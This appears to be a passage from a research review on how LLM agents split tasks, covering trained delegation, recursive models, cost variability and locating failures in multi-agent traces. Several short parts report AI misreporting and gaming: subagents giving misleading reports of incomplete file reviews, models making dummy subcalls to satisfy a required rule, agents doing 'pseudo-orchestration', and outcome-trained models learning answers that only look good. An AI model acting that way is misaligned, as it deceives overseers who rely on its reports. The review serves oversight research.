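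Most of the original gap arose because the agent had no tools when it answered directly, so it could search the web only by delegating. Web search is very useful on HotpotQA and much less so on the other five tests, which cover maths and science. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that training taught the agent when to delegate. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions solved.

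| Main agent | Questions | Answers directly | Chooses | Must use subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | HotpotQA (200) | 95 | 106 | 163 |
| Untrained | Maths and science (488) | 397 | 342 | 359 |
| Trained | HotpotQA (200) | 103 | 169 | 167 |
| Trained | Maths and science (488) | 428 | 436 | 439 |

The untrained agent solved 74 fewer questions when it could choose than when it had to delegate, and 57 of those were on HotpotQA. Its main mistake was failing to look things up. On maths and science, it did worse when it could choose than in either of the other modes, so either it chose badly or the instructions about how to choose made its answers worse.

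After training, the agent solved only 8 to 11 more of the 488 maths and science questions with subagents than by answering directly. The training itself helped more, raising the number it solved directly from 397 to 428.

Li and colleagues' headline result is a lead of 10.9 points over the best baseline, Self-Refine, in which a single model criticises and revises its own answer. The table shows that Self-Refine solved 435 maths and science questions, almost as many as the trained agent. Nearly all of the lead came from HotpotQA, where Self-Refine had no web search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the HotpotQA results should therefore be read separately.

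One baseline uses real fixed recipes from AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow in advance. Li and colleagues reused workflows that AFlow's developers had released for other tests. These solved 432 of the maths and science questions, compared with 436 for the trained agent when it could choose. The agent solved 11 more maths questions and 7 fewer science questions. The recipes hadn't been tuned for these tests, and the comparison doesn't control for computation, but the result gives little reason to prefer splits chosen at run time on questions like these.

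Another oddity is that the agent learned when not to delegate, even though every training example contained a program and none showed a question it should answer directly. It used fewer subagents overall only because it answered some questions itself. On the rest, it used about 4.6 subagents per question, slightly more than when it always had to delegate.

Training had a clearer effect on the programs themselves. The untrained agent usually passed the whole problem to one subagent or started several that didn't use each other's work. In 12.6% of its programs, one subagent's output was given to another with instructions to use it, compared with 97.7% after training. On a question about counting palindromes, the untrained agent used one subagent, which made an arithmetic error and answered 59. The trained agent had three subagents solve the problem by different methods and a fourth compare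 their answers, and all four got 62.

In that program, each of the three solved the whole problem rather than a part of it. On the maths tests, solvers and checkers made up more than 90% of the subagents, so the gains there may come largely from repeated attempts and checking. On HotpotQA, the trained agent did divide the work. For example, it looked up the city where a venue is located, then that city's nickname.

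The second stage of training raised the score by 2.6 points when the agent had to delegate and by 3.5 points when it could choose whether to. The gain may come from the better examples or just from more training. Li and colleagues note that separating the two would require training on a random selection of examples of the same size, but they don't report results from such a test.

### Does a good split always exist?

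A model can find a good split only if one exists. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that every problem a computer can solve has a recursive split, and that this split can make the context needed at any moment exponentially smaller.

The theorem concerns a language model whose subcalls can make further subcalls. It limits the length *S* of the longest single context, including the input, but not the total length of all the contexts that are waiting for answers. For an input of length *n* and any *S* of at least *n*, it states that

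TIME(2^O(*S*)) ⊆ RM(O(*S*), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts no longer than a constant multiple of *S*. The two infinity signs mean that the recursion depth and the total number of tokens are unlimited.

One of the proofs breaks a computation into nested questions about what a memory cell contains at a given step. The model answers each question by first working out what the relevant cells contained one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the input and a few extra tokens that identify the step and the cell.

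This split always works but is impractical, because the recursion can be as deep as the computation is long and may repeat the same question many times. If each question leads to three about the previous step, a 20-step computation takes about 3.5 billion calls. Storing the answers would avoid much of this repetition, but the basic model doesn't store them.

The theorem also doesn't show that a model would find such a split. It proves that suitable model weights exist for each problem, and a mathematician constructs them in the proof. In that sense, the split is a fixed recipe built into the model. Choosing a split for an unfamiliar problem is much harder, and the LongCoT-mini results show that a model can fail even when a good split is available.

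The theory helps explain when deeper recursion should matter. Yang, Srebro and Li show that one level of subcalls is enough to match the best possible method that keeps everything in a single context, such as one that regularly summarises its work, and that only deeper recursion can do better. In practice, going beyond one level clearly helped GPT-5 only on OOLONG-Pairs, so most current benchmarks may not need deeper recursion. The theorem also assumes that the whole input fits in each context, so it has little bearing on tasks such as BrowseComp-Plus, where the size of the input is the main problem.

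In the experiments in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, the researchers supplied the splits. They trained one model on recursive solutions to Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and another on an exact solver's solutions to 4×4 Go positions. Both models became more accurate on long problems while using short contexts. According to the conference abstract, the satisfiability model, with 3 billion parameters, significantly outperformed frontier models. But it had been trained on this kind of problem, while the frontier models had only been prompted, so the comparison doesn't show that recursion was the reason.

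### Why hiding the rest of the problem can help

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, studies whether separate contexts change what a model learns. The researchers trained two small models on the same worked solutions to arithmetic expressions. At each step, one model saw the entire solution so far, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, while the other saw only its current subproblem. For example, in add(square(double(2)), 1), the second model would work out double(2) in a separate context and pass back only the 4. All answers were single digits because the arithmetic kept only the last digit.

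With enough training data, both models were nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind. The difference appeared when the solutions were longer than any in training, where the longest had 595 tokens:

| Length compared with the training limit | Sees everything (%) | Sees only the subproblem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2 | 99.6 |
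| 3 to 5 times | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| More than 5 times | 9.7 | 76.4 |

With ten possible answers, a score near 10% is about what guessing would give.

Yang and colleagues explain this with a theory of shortcuts. Suppose *x* is the whole solution so far and Π(*x*) is the part that belongs to the current subproblem. The right next step depends only on that part, so the correct rule has the form *g*(Π(*x*)). But a model given all of *x* may learn a simpler rule that also fits the training data, such as copying a number that appeared earlier. If learning favours the simplest rule that fits, the model will learn the shortcut. The researchers prove that if the shortcut is simpler than every correct rule based only on the subproblem, the model must get at least one training subproblem wrong when given only that subproblem.

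They then planted shortcuts in the training data to see whether this happens. In one test, a number from deep inside the solution always matched the final answer during training but not afterwards. The model that saw everything got 7.0% of the new problems right, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted number. The other model, which couldn't see that number, got 87.3% right. Across six tests of this kind, the model that saw everything never scored above 15%, and the other never scored below 86%.

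This supports one argument for subcalls, that a fresh context can protect a model from misleading information. It also fits the earlier result from decomposed prompting, where separate prompts worked better than the same procedure written as one long chain. But the training data specified every split, so the experiment doesn't test how well a model chooses splits.

The benefit also depends on each subproblem containing everything needed to solve it. This is automatic for arithmetic expressions but not for most real tasks. Shen and colleagues found that agents in separate contexts often repeated each other's work, and DynaFlow's second training stage was meant to fix missing information, among other defects. A person or program has to choose what information each subcall gets, and the harm from a poor choice can outweigh the benefit of a fresh context.

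### Reusing splits that worked before

In *MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a library of procedures from tasks it has completed successfully, then adapts them to new tasks instead of inventing a new split each time. This approach falls between a fixed recipe and a split chosen from scratch. The library is somewhat like λ-RLM's menu of six plans, but its entries come from experience and the agent can use parts of them.

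The library describes progress in general terms, such as whether the agent is holding the required object and whether the object is clean. Each procedure leads from one state of progress to another and lists its steps and which ones must come first. So a procedure learned from cleaning a mug can also help the agent clean a plate.

The system may also have to learn which facts are worth recording. If the library records only whether the agent is holding the object, it can't distinguish an agent holding a clean mug from one holding a dirty mug, although only the first is ready to put the mug away. When the system adds a new fact such as cleanliness, it goes back through its past runs and re-sorts the procedures.

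The library stays fixed during a test. The agent starts with a plan, improves it using the stored procedures, and revises it if progress stalls. It can also add steps that aren't in the library.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using several Qwen models. The system had the highest average score in four of five settings, including a success rate of 86.3% on ALFWorld with the small Qwen3-4B. It also used fewer tokens than ReAct in all five, but that count excludes the tokens a separate model, GLM-5.3-Flash, used to build the library beforehand. The library saves tokens overall only if the agent does enough similar tasks to offset those used to build it.

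Across a wider set of benchmarks, stored procedures helped when they covered most of a task and made little difference when they covered almost none of it. When they covered part of the task, the agent did worse than it did without them. The agent may be more likely to follow a procedure that nearly fits than one that is obviously irrelevant, and may then skip a step that the new task needs. An agent that reuses old splits therefore still has to judge whether a procedure fits the task, and it can judge wrongly.

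## How far can cost, running time and stopping be predicted?

A model that chooses how to split a task also chooses how much work to do. Developers can cap that work, and some caps barely lower accuracy, but a limit on recursion depth does little to make the cost of a run predictable. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of a recursive language model's cost was three times the mean. The total cost of many runs is easier to predict.

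### Why a depth limit bounds so little

Suppose every call makes *b* subcalls and there are three levels below the first call. The total number of calls is

1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³.

That is 156 calls when *b* is 5, 1,111 when it is 10 and 3,616 when it is 15. If the model picks *b*, the number of calls can vary 23-fold between *b* = 5 and *b* = 15 under the same depth limit. Nothing prevents the model from picking 50, which gives 127,551 calls.

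A limit of one level can be just as loose. A program that makes one subcall for each of 3,000 questions makes 3,001 calls, more than three full levels with 14 subcalls each. The total can be higher still, because a subcall with its own REPL takes several turns. With *b* = 10 and three levels, 111 of the 1,111 calls have a REPL. If each of those takes ten turns, the total rises to 2,110. Yang and colleagues treat depth and the number of calls as separate resources in their theory of recursive models. In the nested-question proof described above, the number of calls grows exponentially with the depth.

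To get a firm ceiling, a developer also has to cap the number of subcalls and turns. For example, with a maximum depth of three, five steps per plan and 20 rounds per executor run, ADaPT can make at most 31 executor runs, or 620 model calls for the executor. But the mug task took only six runs, so this ceiling is a poor guide to the cost of a typical task.

A developer using a fixed recipe, such as the one with 30 batches, knows the count in advance. The formula in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* predicts the count for λ-RLM, which also finished sooner than model-written programs.

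With some model-chosen splits, the number of remaining calls becomes predictable partway through. In least-to-most prompting, the calls can be counted once the model has listed the subproblems, so a user could approve or reject the cost at that point. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses estimates to choose the split itself. It breaks a task into its smallest parts, then merges parts where merging lowers the estimated total of failure risk, running time and a penalty for creating new agents.

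The finished plan shows the number of subtasks before any of them runs. The system then checks each result against conditions written into the plan. If a subtask fails, the system assigns it to another agent or, if necessary, splits it further, so the number of subtasks can still rise. The system beat single agents by 7 to 12% with the same limit on turns. However, Guo and colleagues designed their new benchmark around tasks that are too hard for one agent, which favours teams.

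### What recursive language models cost in practice

OOLONG is the best benchmark for studying the spread in cost, because every input has about 131,000 tokens. On CodeQA, inputs range from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens, so some of the spread comes from differences in input size. The table gives the cost per question on OOLONG with GPT-5, based on 50 questions.

| System | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as a multiple of the mean |
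|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $0.14 | $0.02 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | $0.13 | $0.01 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with subcalls | $0.85 | $1.27 | 1.5 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | $0.37 | $0.42 | 1.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | $0.43 | $0.85 | 2.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | $1.10 | $3.25 | 3.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | $0.51 | $0.54 | 1.1 |

Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation three times the mean implies that a few runs were very expensive. For example, one run costing $24 and 49 runs costing $0.64 each would produce the depth-2 figures. The depth-3 system was cheaper and less variable than the depth-2 one, which also suggests that a few unusual runs had a large effect.

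CodeAct's costs also varied widely, probably because the model also controls when it stops, so recursion isn't the only cause of the spread. On OOLONG-Pairs, the depth-1 system cost twice as much as GPT-5 alone, but the standard deviation was about the same fraction of the mean for both.

At depth 1, Zhang and colleagues found that the median run cost less than the median call to the plain model, but the mean was higher because of a few long runs. A developer who tests the system on a handful of inputs can therefore underestimate its cost. If 5% of runs are very expensive, ten test runs will include none of them about 60% of the time.

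The total cost of many runs is much easier to predict than the cost of one. If the depth-2 system's true mean is $1.10 and runs are independent, 1,000 questions will cost about $1,100, with a standard deviation of about $103. The true mean is harder to know. With only 50 runs, the estimate of $1.10 has a standard error of 46 cents.

Zhang and colleagues describe 95th-percentile running times as extremely long, mainly because their program made subcalls one after another. Running the subcalls in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of tokens.

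Even someone who reads the model's program may not be able to tell how many calls it will make. In the run on 3,182 questions described earlier, Qwen3-Coder made 382 subcalls in one step, and one block of code took 112 seconds. That block processes about 1,000 questions in batches of 30, but if a batch causes an error, it classifies that batch's questions one at a time. If each batch normally takes one call, the block makes 34 calls when there are no errors and more than 1,000 when every batch fails.

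A high number of subcalls doesn't reliably show that a run has gone wrong. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 subcalls in the OOLONG runs it got right, far more than GPT-5 used, but Qwen3-8B tended to make more subcalls in the runs it got wrong. A developer therefore has to set a different subcall threshold for each model.

### A reproduction with deeper recursion

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang tested recursive language models using DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. He ran 20 questions once in each condition. The OOLONG inputs were up to about 65,000 tokens long, half the length Zhang and colleagues used. The table gives scores in percent.

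| Task and model | Direct call | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question with a direct call, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi at depth 2 was the slowest condition overall, at 545.5 seconds per question.

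Wang looked at DeepSeek's replies on OOLONG and found that the model had worked out the answers but scored zero because it wrapped them in long explanations, which the scoring program rejected. The rise from 0 to 42.1 therefore doesn't show that recursion improved the model's reasoning, although Wang's main text presents it that way.

The sample is too small to support the claim that a second level of recursion makes models overthink. From depth 1 to depth 2, the four scores fell by the equivalent of three questions, none, fewer than two, and one. DeepSeek's full drop on S-NIAH, from 20 correct answers to 14, is unlikely to be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that recursion is a poor choice when a direct call already works, as it did for both models on S-NIAH and for Kimi on OOLONG.

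The increases in running time are too large to be noise, but token use didn't rise with them. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek's average token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, while running time nearly quadrupled. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in slow loops. In one OOLONG run, DeepSeek took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens, so a cap on tokens might not have stopped it.

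Other runs took a long time and still gave wrong answers. DeepSeek took 260.5 seconds to respond to a request for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, then listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from its training. Kimi ran for more than 20 minutes on an OOLONG question and returned lines of Python code instead of the number.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Zhang and colleagues' costs vary partly because questions differ and partly because runs on the same question differ. Studies that repeat the same task can separate the two effects.

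*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of consistency: whether repeated runs all succeed or fail, whether they take similar steps, and whether they use similar resources. Agents can vary in all three even when a developer sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), the hardware that runs a model introduces small differences. One different token can then lead to a different action and path.

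Average scores usually hide this variation. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature zero. Its success rate rose from 88% to 91%, but six tasks went from success to failure and nine went from failure to success. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's average score in each scaffold had a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points over three runs, but the gap between its best and worst runs on a single task averaged 15.4 points.

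This variation can also make one system look better than another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested six pairings of coding agents and models, with 52 runs each. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Many comparisons of splits in earlier sections use one run per task, so small differences in them deserve little weight.

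For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times with each of eight models. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference was 30-fold. The agent worked on each task in one continuous history, without subagents, so deciding how to split a task isn't the only source of unpredictable costs.

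Runs tend to vary less when the agent has fewer choices to make. In *ContractBench* (2026), eight of 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs, especially tasks where the agent had to decide when to act. The other 25 gave nearly the same result every time. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that repeated reviews of the same code change had fairly stable costs. For two of three models, over 94% of the variation in cost came from differences between code changes rather than between repeated runs, after allowing for the study's other variables. For the third, the figure was about 70%.

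A simple calculation shows why letting the model choose the number of calls matters. Let *N* be the number of calls in a run, and let each call cost *μ* on average with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the calls are independent of each other and of *N*, the variance of the total cost is

E[*N*] × *σ*² + *μ*² × Var(*N*).

Suppose each call costs 1 cent on average, with a standard deviation of half a cent. A fixed recipe of 30 calls costs 30 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 cents. If the model instead makes 10 or 50 calls with equal probability, the average is still 30 cents, but the standard deviation is about 20 cents. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the number of calls. None of the studies above measures this difference directly by running a fixed and a model-chosen split repeatedly on the same tasks.

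Models predict their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues found that models' predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low. Human ratings of difficulty were also only a weak guide. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast during the run and gives a range of likely totals, so it could warn a user partway through. Its average error was 14.5% lower than that of the best alternative in each comparison.

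Clearer instructions may also help. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), reducing a full task specification to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. An orchestrator writes the instructions for its subagents, so vague instructions might raise its costs too, though the study didn't test this.

### What do limits cost in accuracy?

The simplest limit is a cap on calls. DSPy, an open-source library for building programs from model calls, includes a recursive language model with one counter for all the subcalls in a run. Each request in a batch counts separately, so the model can't get around the cap by sending 1,000 requests together. When the model exceeds the cap, it receives an error message and can finish the task in ordinary code. On a list of unlabelled questions, that could mean using keyword search, which works badly.

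*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the cap affects two controllers that delegate work to the same coding agents. The task was to rebuild a program by reading its documentation and running the original. One controller chooses each action in a single call. The other first goes through four stages: assessing progress, proposing options, weighing their cost and writing the instructions. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

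| Controller and model | Cap of 400 calls | Cap of 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, GPT-5.5 | about 64 | 63.7 |
| Four stages, GPT-5.5 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Single call, Opus 4.8 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| Four stages, Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 67.2 |

Under the tighter cap, the four-stage controller lost 7 to 11 points and the simpler one lost less than 3. With GPT-5.5, the simpler controller used roughly 216 calls, about 18% of the larger allowance, so it would normally have finished within either cap. Planning each decision in detail also uses calls, which can do more harm than good when few are available.

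A cap on calls limits spending only if something also limits the size of each call. One hundred calls could use 100,000 tokens if each reads 1,000, or over 27 million if each fills GPT-5's context window. The cap also doesn't limit the code a model runs between calls. Dahal and colleagues noticed that recursive language models often solved problems in Python instead of delegating them. When the researchers required every block of code to make a subcall, the models made dummy subcalls and still solved the problems in code.

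Banning subcalls altogether is a stricter limit, but it doesn't always make costs lower or more predictable, as Zhang and colleagues' results with GPT-5 show. Each cost is the mean followed by the standard deviation.

| Benchmark | Cost without subcalls | Cost with one level | Change in score from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | $0.18 ± 0.56 | $0.11 ± 0.10 | −4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | $0.44 ± 0.90 | $0.99 ± 1.22 | −3.3 |
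| OOLONG | $0.37 ± 0.42 | $0.43 ± 0.85 | −20 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | $0.69 ± 1.16 | $0.33 ± 0.20 | −14.1 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, the ban on subcalls doubled the average cost and made it much more variable. The main model may have spent many turns writing code to do work that a few cheap subcalls could have done. The ban was more useful on BrowseComp-Plus, where it halved the average cost and lowered the score by about three points. The effect also depends on the model and perhaps on chance, since the replication by Alizadeh and colleagues found the opposite effect on CodeQA for each model.

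Timeouts could cut short runs like Kimi's 20-minute failure. Zhang and colleagues recommend them but don't measure how many correct answers would be lost. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the loss could be small, at least for coding. When they ranked the four runs on each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. But a timeout applies the same limit to every task, so it would also stop runs on tasks that need more time.

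When the controller stops a run, it can save any finished work. *RVLM* (2026), a recursive system for models that read images as well as text, looks for a completed report in the REPL when the model fails to return it properly. A similar rule might have recovered the list of 8,515 pairs that Qwen3-Coder built but never returned.

*RVLM* also stops a run early if it has passed its recommended number of turns and the last two were unproductive. A turn counts as productive if it makes a subcall, prints at least 20 characters of output or creates a useful new variable. This rule would catch a stalled model, but probably not one that keeps repeating itself. Qwen3-Coder, for example, repeatedly rebuilt its list of pairs and made new subcalls each time, so the rule would have counted those turns as productive.

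Using a direct call for easy tasks can save time without losing accuracy. On Wang's S-NIAH questions, a direct call would have saved DeepSeek 86 seconds per question and raised its score by 15 points compared with depth 1. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same choice would have lowered GPT-5's score on OOLONG by 12 points. The controller therefore has to judge whether a direct call will work for a particular model and input, and a rule based only on task type would get some of these cases wrong.

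## Can the steps of a model-chosen split be traced and checked?

A scaffold can record every instruction and result in a run, whether the split was chosen by a model or fixed in advance. But the record doesn't show why a model split the task as it did, and it is hard to find the step that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had GPT-4o examine the logs of failed multi-agent runs. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the faulty step was right in 14.2%. Later methods do better, but they still miss the exact step more often than they find it.

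### What each method leaves behind

A fixed recipe produces the same labelled steps on every run. On the file of 3,000 questions, the 30-batch recipe leaves 30 records, each with 100 questions and six counts, followed by a sum. If batch 17 comes out wrong, a tester can look at batch 17 in other runs or write a script that compares them all. λ-RLM has much the same advantage because ordinary software carries out its plan.

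When the model chooses the split, the number and meaning of the steps can change between runs, so a script that checks one run may not work on the next. The kind of record also depends on the method:

| Method | What a run leaves | What a checker still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | The same labelled steps every time | Whether there are errors inside a step |
| Least-to-most prompting | A list of subproblems with their answers | Whether the list covers the whole problem |
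| ADaPT | A tree of tasks, with an attempt and a verdict for each | Whether the verdicts are true |
| Recursive language model | Code, its output, and the text of each subcall | Whether the code suits the task and the replies are right |
| Orchestrator with subagents | Instructions and reports in prose | Whether the reports match what the subagents did |

Prose reports are the least reliable of these records. A subagent may read 2,000 of the 3,000 questions and report that locations are the most common category without mentioning the 1,000 it didn't read. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports of this kind in most of their incomplete file reviews, so a checker needs the subagent's own record of what it opened.

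Sometimes there is no split to check. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "pseudo-orchestration", in which an agent that is supposed to delegate does most of the reasoning itself and never writes out subtasks that anyone could verify.

### What a log leaves out

With a fixed recipe, the developer can explain the split, and the explanation holds for every run. A model can also write a reason for its split, but that reason is itself generated text and may not match what produced the choice.

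Many commercial models hide their reasoning. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that the real failure may happen in that hidden reasoning and become visible only later in the run. Rerunning the task with one change to the prompt gives better evidence, because it shows whether that part of the prompt affects the split.

It can also be unclear which step caused an error. Suppose a search agent invents a date at step 4, and a checking agent approves it at step 6. Zhang, Yin and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is the one at step 4. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Under their rules that is step 6, because the checking agent was supposed to catch such mistakes and could still have saved the run. Both definitions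 are reasonable, but a developer would fix a different agent depending on which one they used.

### Why oversight researchers care

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed HCH, an idealised way of answering hard questions whose name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question, can put subquestions to copies of themselves, and combines the copies' answers. Each copy can consult further copies. An overseer can check whether any answer in the resulting tree follows from its subanswers, so nobody has to understand the whole tree. Trust in the final answer depends on every such step being small enough to check.

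Checking a model's steps matters because people may be unable to judge the final answers of very capable systems directly. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) give the examples of long-range forecasts and the policy decisions based on them. A model trained only on whether its answers look good may learn to produce answers that look good but are worse in ways that are hard to measure. Reppert and colleagues argue for supervising a model's steps instead of training it on outcomes. They worked at Ought, a research organisation that built an AI research assistant.

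In HCH, a person chooses the subquestions. If a model chooses them, every step may be readable and correct while the split leaves out something important. For example, a model might split "Can this patient take ibuprofen?" into "Is the patient allergic to it?" and "What is a safe dose?" Both answers could be right, and the conclusion could follow from them. But if the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the combination could cause dangerous bleeding. An overseer who checks each answer will not catch this, because neither subquestion asks about other drugs.

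To notice the omission, the overseer has to compare the split with the original question, which takes some knowledge of the whole problem. HCH was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A model-chosen split needs a new review for each run. A developer's recipe can leave out the same question, but it will do so every time, so one good review protects all later runs.

### Repairing a split by reading its traces

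Reppert and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that people can use traces to improve a system. They started with a simple split, ran it on research papers with known answers, looked for the step that had failed, and then improved that step or split it further. They also built ICE, a tool that displays every call in a run with its inputs and outputs.

One task was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The original system picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and asked a model about it, which was right for 71% of 48 test papers. In all 14 errors, the trial had used a placebo, but the system had not picked the passage that stated this most clearly. The new version asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. It also listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any had received a placebo. With these changes, accuracy rose to 98%.

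The traces then showed that nearly all of the gain came from asking about every paragraph. The check on trial groups contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a possible placebo group, it also flagged that participants might have known which group they were in, and returned "unclear". The step seemed sensible, so the developers might have kept relying on it if they had seen only the final score.

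Another task was to find how many participants had followed a trial's instructions. The original system was right 53% of the time, and accuracy rose to 77% when Reppert and colleagues gave its answering step the correct passages by hand. This test directly measured how much the search for passages contributed to the errors, and it was easy to run because every paper went through the same two steps.

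The results may be somewhat inflated. The number of errors that Reppert and colleagues describe matches the number the original system made on the test papers, so they may have examined those papers before finishing the new version. A simple keyword search also scored 94% on the placebo question, but it was right only 10% of the time when it had to describe the placebo, compared with 65% for the final system.

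The developers wrote these splits themselves, leaving only occasional choices to the model, and always had the correct answers. The study therefore shows that reading traces helps people repair a mostly fixed recipe. A repair to a model-chosen split is less certain to last, because the model may split the next paper differently.

### How well can people and models find the faulty step?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. With six expert annotators, they identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Developers can use this list to know what to look for, but they still have to find the step that caused a particular wrong answer.

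Finding the agent and step responsible for a failure is slow work even for experts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs, and three experts took about 84 hours in total to label them, or 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that the annotators of its benchmark, TraceElephant, had an initial agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the models' "errors" on these benchmarks may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

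The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of several automated methods. A "generated team" is one that the system Captain-Agent assembled for the task. The fixed team is Magentic-One.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | Who&When, generated teams | 54.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | Who&When, fixed team | 55.2 | 5.3 |
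| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Who&When, generated teams | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Who&When, fixed team | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Agent that browses the full trace (Chen and colleagues) | TraceElephant, generated teams | 67.1 | 30.6 |
| Agent that browses the full trace | TraceElephant, fixed team | 67.0 | 30.8 |

These judges had the correct answer to the task, which a user checking a new answer would not have. Without the correct answer, all three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried on the generated teams did worse than random guessing. They found the faulty step 13.5% to 16.6% of the time, compared with 19.1% for guessing.

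A more recent method, *FALAT* (2026), found the right step in 46.0% of runs by generated teams and the right agent in 68.0%. For runs by a hand-crafted system, it found the right step in 29.1% and the right agent in 73.0%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that every method it tested was much worse at finding the step than the agent.

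An approximate location may be enough for debugging. The fixed team's logs in Who&When had up to 130 steps, and GPT-4o came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Combining many unreliable judgements also helps. All the methods correctly identified which agent in the fixed team caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. This kind of count works because the same agents appear in every run, so it is much less useful when a system creates a new team for each task.

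More complete records help a judge find the step where a run went wrong. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues recorded both. When they hid the inputs and the description of the system from a judge that read the whole log at once, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 28% to 16%. With the inputs, a judge can tell whether an agent reasoned badly or never received the information it needed. This matters when checking a split, because dividing a task also divides the information. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised average step accuracy further, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

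Errors in the split may be especially hard to find. In TraceElephant, planners and orchestrators caused 18% to 29% of failures, often by dividing the task badly or picking the wrong agent. With the fixed team, the judge found 8% of errors made early in a run, compared with 52% of late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes such as a bad split may cause no visible problem until a later step fails.

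Sometimes a failure can't be traced to a single step, because several agents may have missed a chance to fix the same error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. The main problems were agents failing to correct mistakes and agreeing on a wrong answer, rather than isolated mistakes in the first round.

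### Are the high scores on newer benchmarks reliable?

Researchers can avoid the cost of expert labels by planting errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs made this way. Its developers took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept the runs that then failed, so they know for certain which step is faulty.

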